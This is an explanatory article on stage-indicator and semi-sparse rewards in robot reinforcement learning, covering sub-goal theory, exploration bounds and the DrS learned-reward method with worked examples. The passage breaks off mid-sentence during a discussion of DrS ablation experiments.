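# Stage-Indicator Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: The Human Effort They Save and Their Sensitivity to Stages and Thresholds

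## What is a stage indicator, and what does it replace?

In reinforcement learning, a stage indicator is a yes/no test of whether an agent has reached a particular sub-goal of its task. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It receives a number called the reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. People have to decide how to set the reward. Rewarding the agent only when it completes the whole task takes a line or two of code but gives it very little to learn from. Writing a formula that scores every moment of the attempt is laborious. Stage indicators are a middle option, in which people write a few tests and put them in order, and the reward increases with each test the agent passes.

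Most research on stage indicators concerns simulated robot arms, and a simple arm task shows all the parts. The arm must pick up an object from a table and hold it still at a goal position, which the simulator chooses at random in the space above the table. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses this task, among others, to test a method also called DrS, short for "Dense reward learning from Stages". The task comes from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated manipulation problems, and its objects include household items such as a coffee can and a cracker box.

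### The task in reinforcement-learning terms

The *state* is the situation at one instant, which here consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the object and the goal. An *action* here is a small shift of the gripper and a setting for its fingers. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from reset to cut-off. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_single_ycb* limits episodes to 50 steps. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

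A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In this work it is a neural network, and it is the thing that training produces. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. A value below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Mu and colleagues set γ to 0.8, which is low (0.99 is more common), so a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth of its full value.

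A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, also defines a second version, which gives the expected return after the agent takes a particular action in that state. A good estimate of value lets the agent judge an action before any reward has arrived. For example, closing the fingers around the object has value because reward usually follows.

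Some methods also use demonstrations and classifiers. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory in which the task succeeds. Mu and colleagues had 100 demonstrations for this task, spread over 74 training objects. Another trained agent produced them, so no person had to steer the arm. A *classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, usually by computing a score. DrS trains one for each stage to guide the agent from one sub-goal to the next.

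### Three ways to pay for the same attempt

The sparse reward, also called a terminal reward, is

R(s) = 1 if the task has succeeded in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding only final success is still common in some of the newest work. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It reports that most methods for training these models by trial and error use this kind of reward, and objects that an attempt that fails only at the last step then earns the same as one that goes wrong at the start.

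The semi-sparse reward is the number of the current stage:

R(s) = k when state s is at stage k.

For the arm, k is 0 before the grasp, 1 once the gripper holds the object, 2 once the object is at the goal, and 3 when nothing there is moving. The agent receives this number at every step, so holding the object at the goal for longer earns more reward.

The hand-written dense reward is longer. Write d for the distance in metres from gripper to object, D for the distance from object to goal, and v for the overall speed of the arm's joints. Let H be 1 if the gripper holds the object and P be 1 if the object is at the goal, and let each be 0 otherwise. ManiSkill's reward for the task is then

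R = [1 − tanh(5d)] + H + H·[1 − tanh(5D)] + H·P + H·P·[1 − tanh(5v)],

except that a state of full success pays a flat 6. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1, so each bracket is 1 at zero distance (or zero speed) and fades as the quantity grows. The factor 5 sets how quickly it fades. With that factor the bracket for reaching is 0.24 when the gripper is 20 cm from the object and 0.76 when it is 5 cm away.

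The table shows all three rewards at six moments of an invented attempt. The calculations are based on two assumptions: the gripper's centre coincides with the object's centre once the arm has hold of it, and the overall joint speed is 0.5 rad/s in the fifth row.

| Moment | Sparse | Semi-sparse | Hand-written dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the object | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 5 cm from the object | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
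| Gripper holds the object, 30 cm from the goal | 0 | 1 | 2.09 |
| Gripper holds the object, 10 cm from the goal | 0 | 1 | 2.54 |
| Object 2 cm from the goal, arm still moving | 0 | 2 | 3.91 |
| Object 2 cm from the goal, everything still | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Return from the first row, γ = 0.8, rows as consecutive steps | 0.33 | 2.95 | 7.05 |

The important difference between the columns is where their values change, not how large the values are. ManiSkill, for instance, also offers a version of its reward divided by 6. The sparse column changes once, at the end. The semi-sparse column changes three times, but it stays flat while the gripper approaches the object and while the arm carries the object 20 cm nearer to the goal. The dense column rises at every row, so almost any small improvement in the arm's movement raises the reward immediately.

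However, López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* that a badly designed dense reward can leave an agent stuck in mediocre behavior or teach it an unintended shortcut, and that the formula must become more complex as tasks get longer. Even for pick-and-place, a relatively simple task, the reward's designer had to choose three graded quantities, a scaling factor for each, and the conditions that switch them on.

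The formula also shows more exactly what stage indicators replace. H and P are yes/no tests. Removing the three brackets leaves H + H·P, which is 0 before the grasp, 1 after it and 2 when the arm has brought the object to the goal. This is the semi-sparse reward without its last step. Mu and colleagues also find stage tests in ManiSkill's reward for opening a cabinet door, among a longer list of distances and speeds. So a person who writes a dense reward for this kind of task is probably writing stage tests anyway. Switching to stage indicators removes the graded terms around those tests and the tuning they need.

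None of this changes what counts as completing the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) distinguishes the true reward, which defines the task, from the designed reward, on which the agent trains. The aim is a policy that scores well on the true reward, which here is the sparse one. The semi-sparse and dense rewards are training aids, and they can in principle change which policy is optimal unless they take a special form such as potential-based shaping.

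### From yes/no tests to one stage number

Mu and colleagues use three indicators for pick-and-place:

- **Grasp:** both fingers touch the object, and the force at the contact points is not zero.
- **Placement:** the object is less than 2.5 cm from the goal position.
- **Stillness:** every joint of the robot moves at less than 0.2 rad/s, and the object moves at less than 3 cm/s.

Only the grasp test was new. The other two tests come from the benchmark's existing success check. ManiSkill2's *Environments*, which lists the tasks in the version they used, gives the same 2.5 cm limit and requires the robot to be at rest.

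Each test marks the end of a stretch of activity. The arm approaches the object until the grasp test is true, carries it until the placement test is true, then settles. The "approach the object" stage has no indicator of its own, which is sensible because it is hard to say when an approach is complete. Yin and colleagues face the same problem in a task where a robot packs a lunch box. They keep a candidate sub-goal only if they can tell from the simulator's state whether it has happened, and if reaching it is real progress. "Approach Box" fails the first condition because it has no reliable cut-off. "Open Gripper" is easy to detect but fails the second, because a gripper also opens during failed attempts.

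The three separate answers still have to be combined into a stage number. Counting the yeses nearly works for pick-and-place, but it fails on the cabinet door, where the robot grasps the handle, pulls the door open, then lets go and leaves the door at rest. When the robot lets go, the grasp test changes back to no and the count drops from 2 to 1, which is the same count as for a robot holding the handle of a closed door. Under a semi-sparse reward, the robot would therefore lose reward for moving on to the last part of the task.

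Mu and colleagues fix this by making a later indicator imply the earlier ones. Their code goes through the list and marks a test as true if the next test is true. A door that is open far enough therefore counts as grasped too, whether or not the hand is still on it. The yeses now form an unbroken run from the front of the list, and their number is k. (The loop as printed works from front to back. That is enough for the two tests in its list, but with more tests the pass should start from the back, or a yes at the end may not reach the beginning.)

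The rule also matters for pick-and-place. ManiSkill samples the goal height from 0 to 30 cm above the object's resting position, so about one goal in twelve is low enough for the arm to slide the object there without gripping it. ManiSkill counts this as success. Under the implication rule, a slid object is at stage 2 when it reaches the goal, but the hand-written formula multiplies every placement term by H, so the object earns nothing for its position until the arm comes to rest and the formula gives the flat 6.

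But the later test has to be strict enough to imply that the earlier ones are true. Testing only for stillness is not enough, because at the start of an episode the object is lying on the table and the arm has yet to move. The test would pass, the rule would mark grasp and placement as true too, and the agent would be at stage 3 before doing anything. The last indicator has to be the complete success check, which requires the object to be at the goal and everything to be at rest. The code for the cabinet door does this by using the benchmark's success signal as the final test.

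Yin and colleagues instead enforce order by giving each sub-goal a list of prerequisites and withholding its reward until all of them are complete. In their lunch-box task, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box. It gets no reward for closing an empty box. Under the implication rule, a closed empty box would count as packed if "box closed" were the last test. Yin and colleagues' scheme also needs a record of what has happened so far in the episode, and it rewards each sub-goal at most once. The stage number in DrS depends only on the current state, so an arm that drops the object on the way to the goal returns to stage 0 and receives less reward.

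Stage numbering varies between papers. In DrS, three indicators give stages 0, 1 and 2, with success as 3. Accordingly, Mu, Liu and Su's *Official implementation of DrS* sets the number of stages to three for pick-and-place and two for turning a faucet. López Escoriza and colleagues give an equivalent definition without separate tests, using "stage indicator" for the whole function that maps a state to its stage number, counted from 1.

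### Who has to answer the tests, and when

A trained policy takes in a state and outputs an action without using the reward, so the stage indicators are needed only during training. Engineers mostly train such agents in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, and then move the policy to a real robot. The simulator already holds the position and speed of every body and the force at every contact, so each of the three tests above is just a comparison of a few of those numbers with a limit.

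The reward can use information that the policy doesn't receive. In the experiments of López Escoriza and colleagues, the policy gets only camera images and the robot's joint readings, while the environment supplies the stage number for the reward. ManiSkill's pick-and-place code, however, includes the result of the grasp test in the agent's observations, so a policy that learned to rely on it would need a substitute on a real robot.

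Training directly on hardware takes more effort, which Mu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They suggest touch sensors for the grasp test, and for placement, either cameras or a calculation of the gripper's position from the joint angles. These are workable, but somebody has to set up the equipment or software, while a simulator provides the same information without that setup.

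The case for stage indicators therefore rests on two testable claims. The first is that they save a worthwhile amount of human work, even after allowing for the tests that a hand-written reward would have contained anyway and for any demonstrations or extra training the method needs. The second is that the exact choice of stages and thresholds does not matter much. Mu and colleagues divide pick-and-place into grasping, placing and coming to rest, while López Escoriza and colleagues consider grasping, lifting and placing the natural division of the same kind of task. The 2.5 cm limit could as easily have been 5 or 10 cm to mark a stage. If training goes well under only one of these choices, people have to tune the stages to find it, which brings back some of the work that stage indicators were meant to remove.

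## Why is it easier to learn from sub-goals than from final success alone?

Both claims assume that an agent learns faster when people reward its sub-goals. We can expect this for two separate reasons. First, an untrained agent reaches its first reward sooner. Second, the information in that reward has fewer steps to travel back to the start of the task. The first effect can be far larger than the second, but it is harder to state precisely in a theorem.

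### The odds of a first reward

An idealised calculation shows the first effect. Suppose a task has three stages and an untrained agent passes each by luck once in 100 tries. Failing a stage ends the try. Suppose also that once a stage has earned the agent a reward, the agent passes it every time.

If only final success pays, the agent needs all three lucky passes in the same try. If every sub-goal pays, it needs about 100 tries to get past the first stage, then starts the second stage on every later try, and so on. In the first case the odds multiply and in the second the waiting times add up:

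final success only: 1/(p₁p₂p₃) tries

all three sub-goals: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ tries

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of passing each stage by luck.

| What earns a reward | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Final success only | 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 |
| Two sub-goals (two of the stages merged into one) | 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100 |
| All three sub-goals | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

With ManiSkill's limit of 50 steps per episode, that is up to 50 million steps against 15,000.

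How much an extra stage helps depends on which stages it separates. Suppose the agent passes one stage half the time and another once in 100 tries. With a reward for each stage, it needs about 2 + 100 = 102 tries. Merging the two stages raises this to about 200, an increase of 98, whereas merging two of the hard stages above adds 9,800 tries.

The difficulty of the hardest stage therefore matters more than the number of stages. If two stages succeed half the time and the third succeeds once in 10,000 tries, an agent rewarded only for final success needs 40,000 tries on average, and an agent rewarded at each stage still needs 10,004. Nearly all of those 10,004 tries go to the hard stage, so only a new sub-goal inside that stage would reduce the total much.

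In real training, agents need many rewards to learn a stage, and they keep making mistakes in stages they have mostly learned. These mistakes have little effect on the argument. If the agent passes a learned stage only 90% of the time, the 300 tries become about 334. The assumption that one reward is enough is less realistic, so the totals are more useful for comparing reward schemes than for predicting training time.

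### How value spreads back from a reward

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise theory of the second effect for tasks with a finite number of states, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It assumes that the agent receives a one-time reward for completing each sub-goal, that these rewards are all the same size, and that the agent can visit each sub-goal state at most once per episode. Unlocking a door that cannot lock again fits this last assumption, but grasping an object with a robot arm does not, because the arm can drop the object and pick it up again.

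Their measure of effort is the number of rounds of *synchronous value iteration*, a calculation that revises the value of every state at once. All values start at zero, and each round applies the rule

V_new(s) = the largest value of r + γV_old(s′) over the available actions,

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state to which it leads. After the calculation, the agent acts greedily, which means that it always takes the action with the highest score.

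Each round carries value one step further back from the goal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of B for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. After one round, the states one step from the goal have value B and all others have zero. After two rounds, the states two steps away have value γB. After k rounds, a state d steps from the goal has value γ^(d−1)B if d is at most k, and zero otherwise. Until value reaches the starting state, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another there.

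This gives Zhai and colleagues' Proposition 4.1: with a final reward only, the greedy agent reaches the goal once the number of rounds is at least

D(start, goal),

the smallest number of steps between the two. Proposition 4.2 covers tasks in which every route passes through the same sub-goals g₁, g₂, …, g_N in the same order. The number of rounds then only has to be at least

max{D(start, g₁), D(g₁, g₂), …, D(g_N, goal)},

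the largest distance between neighbouring sub-goals, counting the start and the goal as the two ends. In both cases the agent takes the shortest path, although that guarantee can fail when a task offers several routes with different sub-goals.

Sub-goals make learning easier because value spreads from several places at once. The agent needs only enough value nearby to find the next sub-goal. It cannot collect the same reward twice, so it always has an incentive to reach the next one.

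Their example is a 4 × 4 grid with walls, where the goal is 8 steps from the start. With only a final reward, the calculation takes 8 rounds. With two sub-goals that divide the route into two gaps of 3 steps and one of 2, it takes 3 rounds, the fewest possible with two sub-goals on an 8-step route. A third sub-goal in the middle of the 2-step gap would not reduce the number of rounds, because the largest gap, which again determines that number, would still be 3 steps.

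### Faster learning in Pacman and mazes

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error. In one test, the agent plays Pacman, where it must eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. It receives a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The three versions below differ only in the reward for eating a pellet, and each win rate is averaged over ten training runs with 100 test games each.

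| Training episodes | No food reward | 1 per pellet | 10 per pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 78.0% | 93.6% |
| 1,500 | 89.5% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| 2,500 | 96.0% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

After 1,000 episodes, the agent without food rewards almost never wins, while the two agents with them win most of their games. By 2,500 episodes, the three agents' win rates are within 2.4 percentage points of each other. The food rewards here make the agent learn faster but don't make it a better player in the end. They would still make the difference between success and failure for a project that can run only 1,000 episodes. A fourth version, which also rewarded the agent for staying alive, did much worse.

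Pacman only loosely matches the theory, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, because the game has some randomness. Their maze tests match it more closely. In a 7 × 7 maze with a single route, they trained 100 agents with a reward of 10 at the goal and another 100 with an extra reward of 1 at marked squares on the way. After 36 episodes, 10 agents in the first group and all 100 in the second reached the goal. In a larger grid with keys and locked doors, 3 agents without sub-goal rewards and 90 with them succeeded after 40 episodes. After 160 episodes, the numbers were 74 and 100, so the agents without sub-goal rewards were again catching up.

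These experiments also include the time that random behaviour takes to find the rewards, which the two propositions leave out. The propositions cover only how fast value spreads once the rewards are known. Value iteration uses the result and the reward of every action in every state, so the final reward enters the calculation in the first round, however unlikely an untrained agent would be to find it.

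The omission matters a great deal. By the measure in Proposition 4.2, N sub-goals can speed up learning by a factor of at most N + 1, because they divide a route into N + 1 gaps. Two sub-goals can therefore make learning at most three times faster, whereas in the idealised calculation above, the same division into three stages cut the number of tries by a factor of more than 3,000. Agents in Pacman and the mazes had to find the rewards as well as learn from them, and the win rates do not separate the two effects.

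### How long it takes to find the reward

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that algorithms that explore purely at random can need exponentially many attempts. For example, if an agent has to make several correct choices in a row, each additional choice multiplies the expected number of attempts before it succeeds.

The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* attempts to put numbers on this with a simple chain. The agent starts on a row of positions, with n₁ of them to its right and n₂ to its left, and can step either way. Stepping off the right end pays 1, stepping off the left end pays nothing, and both end the attempt. For a simplified learner, the thesis gives these totals for the steps needed to find the best policy:

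- **Final reward only:** at least 2^(n₁−1) on average.
- **With novelty bonuses**, which are extra rewards for entering rarely visited states: n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2).
- **With novelty bonuses and a reward learned from past successes:** at most n₁ + n₂ + 2.

For the sizes used in the thesis's experiments, 20 positions on the right and 40 on the left, these come to 524,288, 1,240 and 62 steps.

The first of these figures is wrong for the chain as the thesis describes it. The thesis's proof adds up the probabilities of successful walks of each possible length but counts only one walk per length, when a walker that wanders back and forth can reach the right end in a huge number of ways. If the untrained learner steps left or right with equal chance, the standard formulas for random walks give it about a two-in-three chance of leaving by the right end, and its first success comes after about 1,200 steps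 on average. Learning the whole chain then takes roughly 12,000 steps. Novelty bonuses still help, but by a factor of about ten instead of more than 400.

When mistakes are final, the number of attempts needed does grow exponentially with the number of steps. If one step to the left ended the attempt, the agent would need 20 steps to the right in a row, which happens by chance about once in a million attempts. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a reward after every fifth correct step would reduce this to 4 × 32 = 128 attempts. A time limit also makes final success rarer. In the thesis's experiments, each attempt on this chain ends after 40 steps, and a random walker reaches the far right position within that time only about once in 700 attempts. A robot arm has both problems, since its episodes are short and an object it knocks out of reach is usually lost until the next reset.

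So how much an agent gains from sub-goals depends on both the number of steps in the task and whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. The thesis does not test sub-goal rewards on the chain, but another of its points holds despite the error in the proof. A reward learned only from past successes has no effect until the first success, so it cannot shorten the initial search by itself.

Novelty bonuses need no knowledge of the task, but unlike sub-goals, they reward the agent for reaching any new state, whether or not it helps with the task. Gupta and colleagues point out that even the best general-purpose exploration methods must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. *DISCOVER* (2025) describes a method that chooses intermediate goals for the agent and learned to solve long tasks with sparse rewards. Rival methods that used curiosity or reward shaping without such goals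 did not reach the target within the allowed number of episodes, even in the simpler settings.

Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable rough guess of each state's value can reduce how much an algorithm needs to explore. Their algorithm starts with a guess of how valuable each state is under the best policy, where the true value is never more than β times the guess. It scales the novelty bonus by the guess, so it visits unpromising states less often. It also caps its value estimates at β times the guess. If an action's best possible value under this cap is clearly below what another action offers, the algorithm soon stops taking that action and stops visiting any states it could reach only that way.

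The result is a bound on *regret*, the total reward the agent misses during training compared with the best policy. For an ordinary version of the algorithm, the main term in the bound grows with the square root of the number of states. With the guess, that number includes only the states the algorithm cannot rule out. Ruling out half of a maze would therefore cut that part of the bound by about 30%, and ruling out 99% would cut it by 90%. The guess also lowers the bound when episodes are long, because the size of the guessed values replaces one factor of the episode length.

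Their maze simulations fit this account. The hints helped more when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, with the goal on one side and useless states on the other, than in a single corridor, where it had only one way to go and so little to rule out.

This supports the idea that task knowledge can direct exploration, but it is only indirect evidence for stage indicators. In the simulations, Gupta and colleagues made the guess by multiplying the correct value of every state by random factors. A stage number contains much less information. It ranks a held object above an object on the table, but it does not distinguish between two positions of an empty gripper. It also has no guaranteed error β, so their bound does not automatically apply to it.

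### Necessary steps that pay nothing

Experiments that switch sub-goal rewards on and off give more direct evidence. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, argue that the usual measure of a task's difficulty, how rarely it gives a reward, does not account for where the rewards are. They treat a task as a network in which states are points and actions are links. A *bottleneck* is a smallest set of links whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal, so any successful attempt has to use one of them. The bottleneck has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of its links gives more than the ordinary reward for a step, which is usually zero. Gripping the object in the pick-and-place task with a sparse reward comes close to this, because gripping gives no reward and most goals are too high to reach without it.

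The first test, which concerns reward frequency alone, used a grid with 101 links, 3 of which led to the goal and gave a reward. Removing up to 4 of the unrewarded links raised the share of rewarded links from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%. By the usual measure this made the task slightly easier, yet agents moving at random reached the goal less often. The example is tiny and was built to make this point, but it shows that a higher share of rewarded actions does not guarantee an easier search.

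The main tests use a grid game in which several agents have to reach an exit. Coloured laser beams block the way and kill any agent of a different colour. An agent of the same colour can stand in a beam to block it while the others cross. An agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, and loses 1 for dying. There is no reward for crossing a laser, even though it is necessary.

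On a map with four agents and three lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts compared five training methods over 4 million steps, with 16 runs of each. Two of the methods, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find useful sub-goals without human help, but neither did better than VDN, a simpler method that does not look for sub-goals and had already failed on this map in earlier work. When the researchers used potential-based shaping to add a reward for crossing the lasers, all five methods learned to bring every agent to the exit. This kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the improvement did not come from making the task itself easier.

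Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can use sub-goals only if they are rewarded. MASER, for example, picks sub-goals by their expected return, and a laser crossing has no visible return until some agent gets from there to a reward. They also say that no existing method can find unrewarded sub-goals, but this is broader than their evidence, which comes from these two methods and a third that looks for bottlenecks in a network built from the states visited so far. On a very simple map, the third method found the bottleneck with one agent but not with three. *DISCOVER* also shows that an algorithm can choose useful intermediate goals in at least some sparse-reward tasks. Molinghen and Lenaerts's experiments do show that a person who names the necessary step can succeed where two methods designed for the purpose fail.

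They also tested the timing of the reward. On a map with two lasers, each agent received a reward the first time it crossed each beam, either at once or after a delay of one to four steps. They gave any outstanding rewards at the end of the episode, so the number of rewards was the same for every delay. Across 30 runs of each version, shorter delays led to better policies. During a four-step delay, an agent takes several other actions, and the learning algorithm has to work out which action led to the reward. A stage indicator avoids most of this problem because the simulator checks it at every step, so the reward for a grasp arrives as soon as the grasp test becomes true.

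## Is the stage number enough, or must the gaps between stages be filled?

A semi-sparse reward is constant within each stage, so the agent still faces the problem of sparse rewards there, on a smaller scale. Mu and colleagues point out that if each stage is treated as its own task, the semi-sparse reward is a sparse reward for that task.

The stage number alone may be enough when every stage is easy. A person could split a hard stage by adding a sub-goal, but only if there is a reliable test for that sub-goal. DrS instead trains a model to score the states within each stage and adds that score to the stage number.

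### How DrS scores the states within a stage

DrS has two phases. In the first, an agent practises on a set of training objects while the program learns a reward from its attempts. In the second, a new agent uses the finished reward to learn from scratch on other objects. The second phase is ordinary reinforcement learning. The first repeats four steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the task.
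2. The program labels each attempt with the highest stage number it reached, and stores it with earlier attempts that have the same label.
3. For each stage k, the program trains a stage discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell attempts labelled above k from attempts labelled k or below.
4. The agent updates its policy, using rewards that the program computes with the current discriminators.

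Pick-and-place has three stages and so three discriminators. The table shows how four typical attempts enter their training data.

| Attempt | Label | Stage 0 discriminator | Stage 1 discriminator | Stage 2 discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper never gets hold of the object | 0 | negative | negative | negative |
| The arm lifts the object, then drops it | 1 | positive | negative | negative |
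| The object reaches the goal, but the arm is still moving at the cut-off | 2 | positive | positive | negative |
| Full success | 3 | positive | positive | positive |

The labels are crude because every state in an attempt gets the same one. The starting position, for example, appears in both good and bad attempts. The discriminator relies on how often a state appears in each group. A gripper hovering just above the object is much more common in attempts that end in a grasp than in attempts that don't, so the discriminator learns to give that state a high score.

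*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) derives the score that an ideal classifier would give. Suppose a state has frequency A in the positive examples and frequency B in the negative ones, and that training uses equal numbers of both. The classifier outputs a probability D that the state comes from a positive example, and training looks for the D that maximises

A·ln D + B·ln(1 − D).

The maximum is where A/D = B/(1 − D), which gives

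D = A/(A + B).

DrS uses the network's raw score before its conversion to a probability. For an ideal classifier this score is ln(A/B). It is positive when the state is more common in good attempts, negative when it is more common in bad ones, and zero when it is equally common in both. The reward is then

R(s′) = k + α·tanh(Discriminator_k(s′)),

where s′ is the state after the action, k is the stage of that state, and α is a constant that limits the size of the correction. With the ideal score, the tanh term simplifies to (A² − B²)/(A² + B²).

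For example, suppose the gripper is 20 cm from the object three times as often in attempts that never reach a grasp as in attempts that do. Then A : B is 1 : 3, the tanh term is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8, and with α = 1/3 the reward is 0 − 0.27 = −0.27. The next table repeats this calculation for the other moments of the pick-and-place attempt, using invented frequencies.

| Moment | A : B | Semi-sparse | Learned dense |
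|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the object | 1 : 3 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Gripper 5 cm from the object | 3 : 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Gripper holds the object, 30 cm from the goal | 1 : 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gripper holds the object, 10 cm from the goal | 2 : 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Object 2 cm from the goal, arm still moving | 1 : 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Object 2 cm from the goal, everything still | none | 3 | 3.00 |

DrS trains no discriminator for the success state, so the reward in the last row is the stage number. The learned reward rises at every row, as the hand-written one did, but without a hand-written formula for distance.

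The constant α can be at most 1/2 if every state at one stage is to earn more than any state at the stage before. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, rewards at stage k lie between k − α and k + α, so the stages stay separate only if k + 1 − α is at least k + α. With DrS's value of 1/3, stage 0 covers −0.33 to 0.33 and stage 1 covers 0.67 to 1.33. With α = 0.6, the two ranges would overlap. An empty gripper in a promising position could earn almost 0.6, while an arm that had just grasped the object might earn little more than 0.4, so the agent could lose reward by completing the sub-goal.

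Demonstrations are optional in DrS, but without them the stage 2 discriminator has no positive examples until the agent first completes the whole task. Mu and colleagues store the demonstrations with the full successes, which gives all three discriminators positive examples from the start. The demonstrations enter only the discriminators' training data, so the agent does not copy them directly.

### Why the discriminator compares success with failure

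Researchers used a classifier's score to train agents well before DrS. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes a method, GAIL, in which a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the discriminator classifies as expert. This gives the agent useful guidance during training, but problems arise when someone reuses the discriminator to train another agent.

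As a GAIL agent improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, until A and B are equal for every state. The ideal output is then 1/2 everywhere, and the raw score is zero. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves the same for the image-generating systems that inspired GAIL, where the best discriminator outputs 1/2 when the generated data match the real data perfectly. For this reason Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. The theory also doesn't constrain the discriminator's output for states that neither the expert nor the trained agent visits, and a new, clumsy agent would spend much of its time in such states.

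DrS avoids this because its stage indicators determine which attempts are positive, regardless of who produced them. An attempt that ended without a grasp remains a failure however good the agent later becomes. DrS also stores old attempts, so the discriminators still have failures to learn from when the agent has almost stopped failing.

Mu and colleagues also analyse the finished reward for a one-stage task with a finite number of states and actions and no randomness. They assume that the policy has become optimal and that newer successes have replaced the oldest stored ones. The stored successes then contain only the shortest routes to the goal. Any action off those routes appears only in failures, so its reward falls towards −1. An agent could therefore act optimally by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, without estimating value. They warn against extending this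 result to robot arms, where states are continuous, the reward depends on how the network fills in between the examples, and full convergence can take a very long time.

A reward that contains a complete solution can still be useful where reusing the policy would fail, as a navigation experiment by Mu and colleagues shows. The agent starts in the bottom room of a 17 × 17 map and has to reach a star in the top room. Mu and colleagues learned the reward on one map and then moved the two gates between the rooms, so the old policy no longer worked. The reward still worked because it favoured moving up and going through a gate whenever one was in the 3 × 3 area around the agent. New agents solved the changed map perfectly with this reward and did poorly with the sparse one. This task was simple enough for a single discriminator with no stage numbers.

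However, a learned reward can also depend on the environment in which it was learned. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward can be safe under every change in the environment's dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. DrS's reward meets this condition because its only input is the state after the action. But Fu and colleagues' guarantee also requires the learned reward to produce the correct optimal policy in the original environment, and Mu and colleagues do not prove that DrS's reward does this for robot tasks. Its transfer to new objects therefore has to be tested by experiment.

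### Results on new objects

Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three families of ManiSkill tasks. In each family, they learned the reward on one set of objects and used it to train new agents on a different set. All the agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages some randomness in the policy. Each result comes from five training runs with different random seeds.

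| Task family | Training objects | Test objects | Learned reward against semi-sparse | Learned reward against hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 74 | about 1,600 | better | comparable |
| Turn a faucet | 10 | 50 | better | comparable |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | better | no claim of parity |

The semi-sparse reward had only limited success within the training budget, so the stage number alone was not enough for these tasks. The learned reward led to faster learning and better final performance. In the first two families, it came close to a reward that experts had written specifically for these tasks, which Mu and colleagues therefore regard as an upper bound.

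Two other learned rewards never produced a success. VICE-RAQ trains a classifier to tell successful states from all others. Mu and colleagues let it check for success as often as it needed, but it failed even on the training objects. They suspect that early in training almost every state is far from success and gets a similarly low score. ORIL learns its reward from recorded data and never checks it against new attempts, so an agent can find states that the classifier wrongly scores highly. Neither method uses stage indicators, so both are weaker baselines than the semi-sparse reward. Their failure shows that training a classifier on successes does not by itself produce a useful reward, but it cannot show how much the stages contributed.

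The comparison with the semi-sparse reward is more informative, though not entirely even. The learned reward came from an earlier phase of training with demonstrations, while an agent on the semi-sparse reward started with nothing. The learning curves for the test objects don't include the training from that first phase. Leaving it out is reasonable if people reuse the reward many times, as they could with the 1,600 pick-and-place objects, but less reasonable for six doors. Mu and colleagues released the trained rewards for all three families with their code, so other researchers working on these tasks can skip the first phase.

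The door results also leave out the easiest cases. Mu and colleagues removed all the cabinets with a single door, because a robot can open them by kicking the side, which agents easily learn to do from a sparse reward. A learned reward can add little when agents find a solution that quickly by chance.

### Which parts of DrS matter

Three further experiments on pick-and-place help to explain the results. In the first, Mu and colleagues trained an ordinary GAIL discriminator on the training objects, then added its score to the semi-sparse stage reward for the test objects, trying several weightings of the two. On the training objects, the GAIL agent ended with a success rate similar to that of the DrS agent. On the test objects, its reward failed to train new agents. An agent's success on the training objects is therefore weak evidence that its reward can be reused to train new agents.

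The theory predicts this result. If the GAIL score is the same everywhere, adding it to the semi-sparse reward gives the agent no guidance beyond the stage number. But the experiment changes both the kind of discriminator and the number, because GAIL had one for the whole task and DrS had three. A fairer test of the success-or-failure comparison would have added a single success-or-failure discriminator for the whole task to the semi-sparse reward.

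The second experiment kept the three discriminators but changed how they form the reward. Instead of taking the stage number and adding the score for the current stage, it added up the scores of all three:
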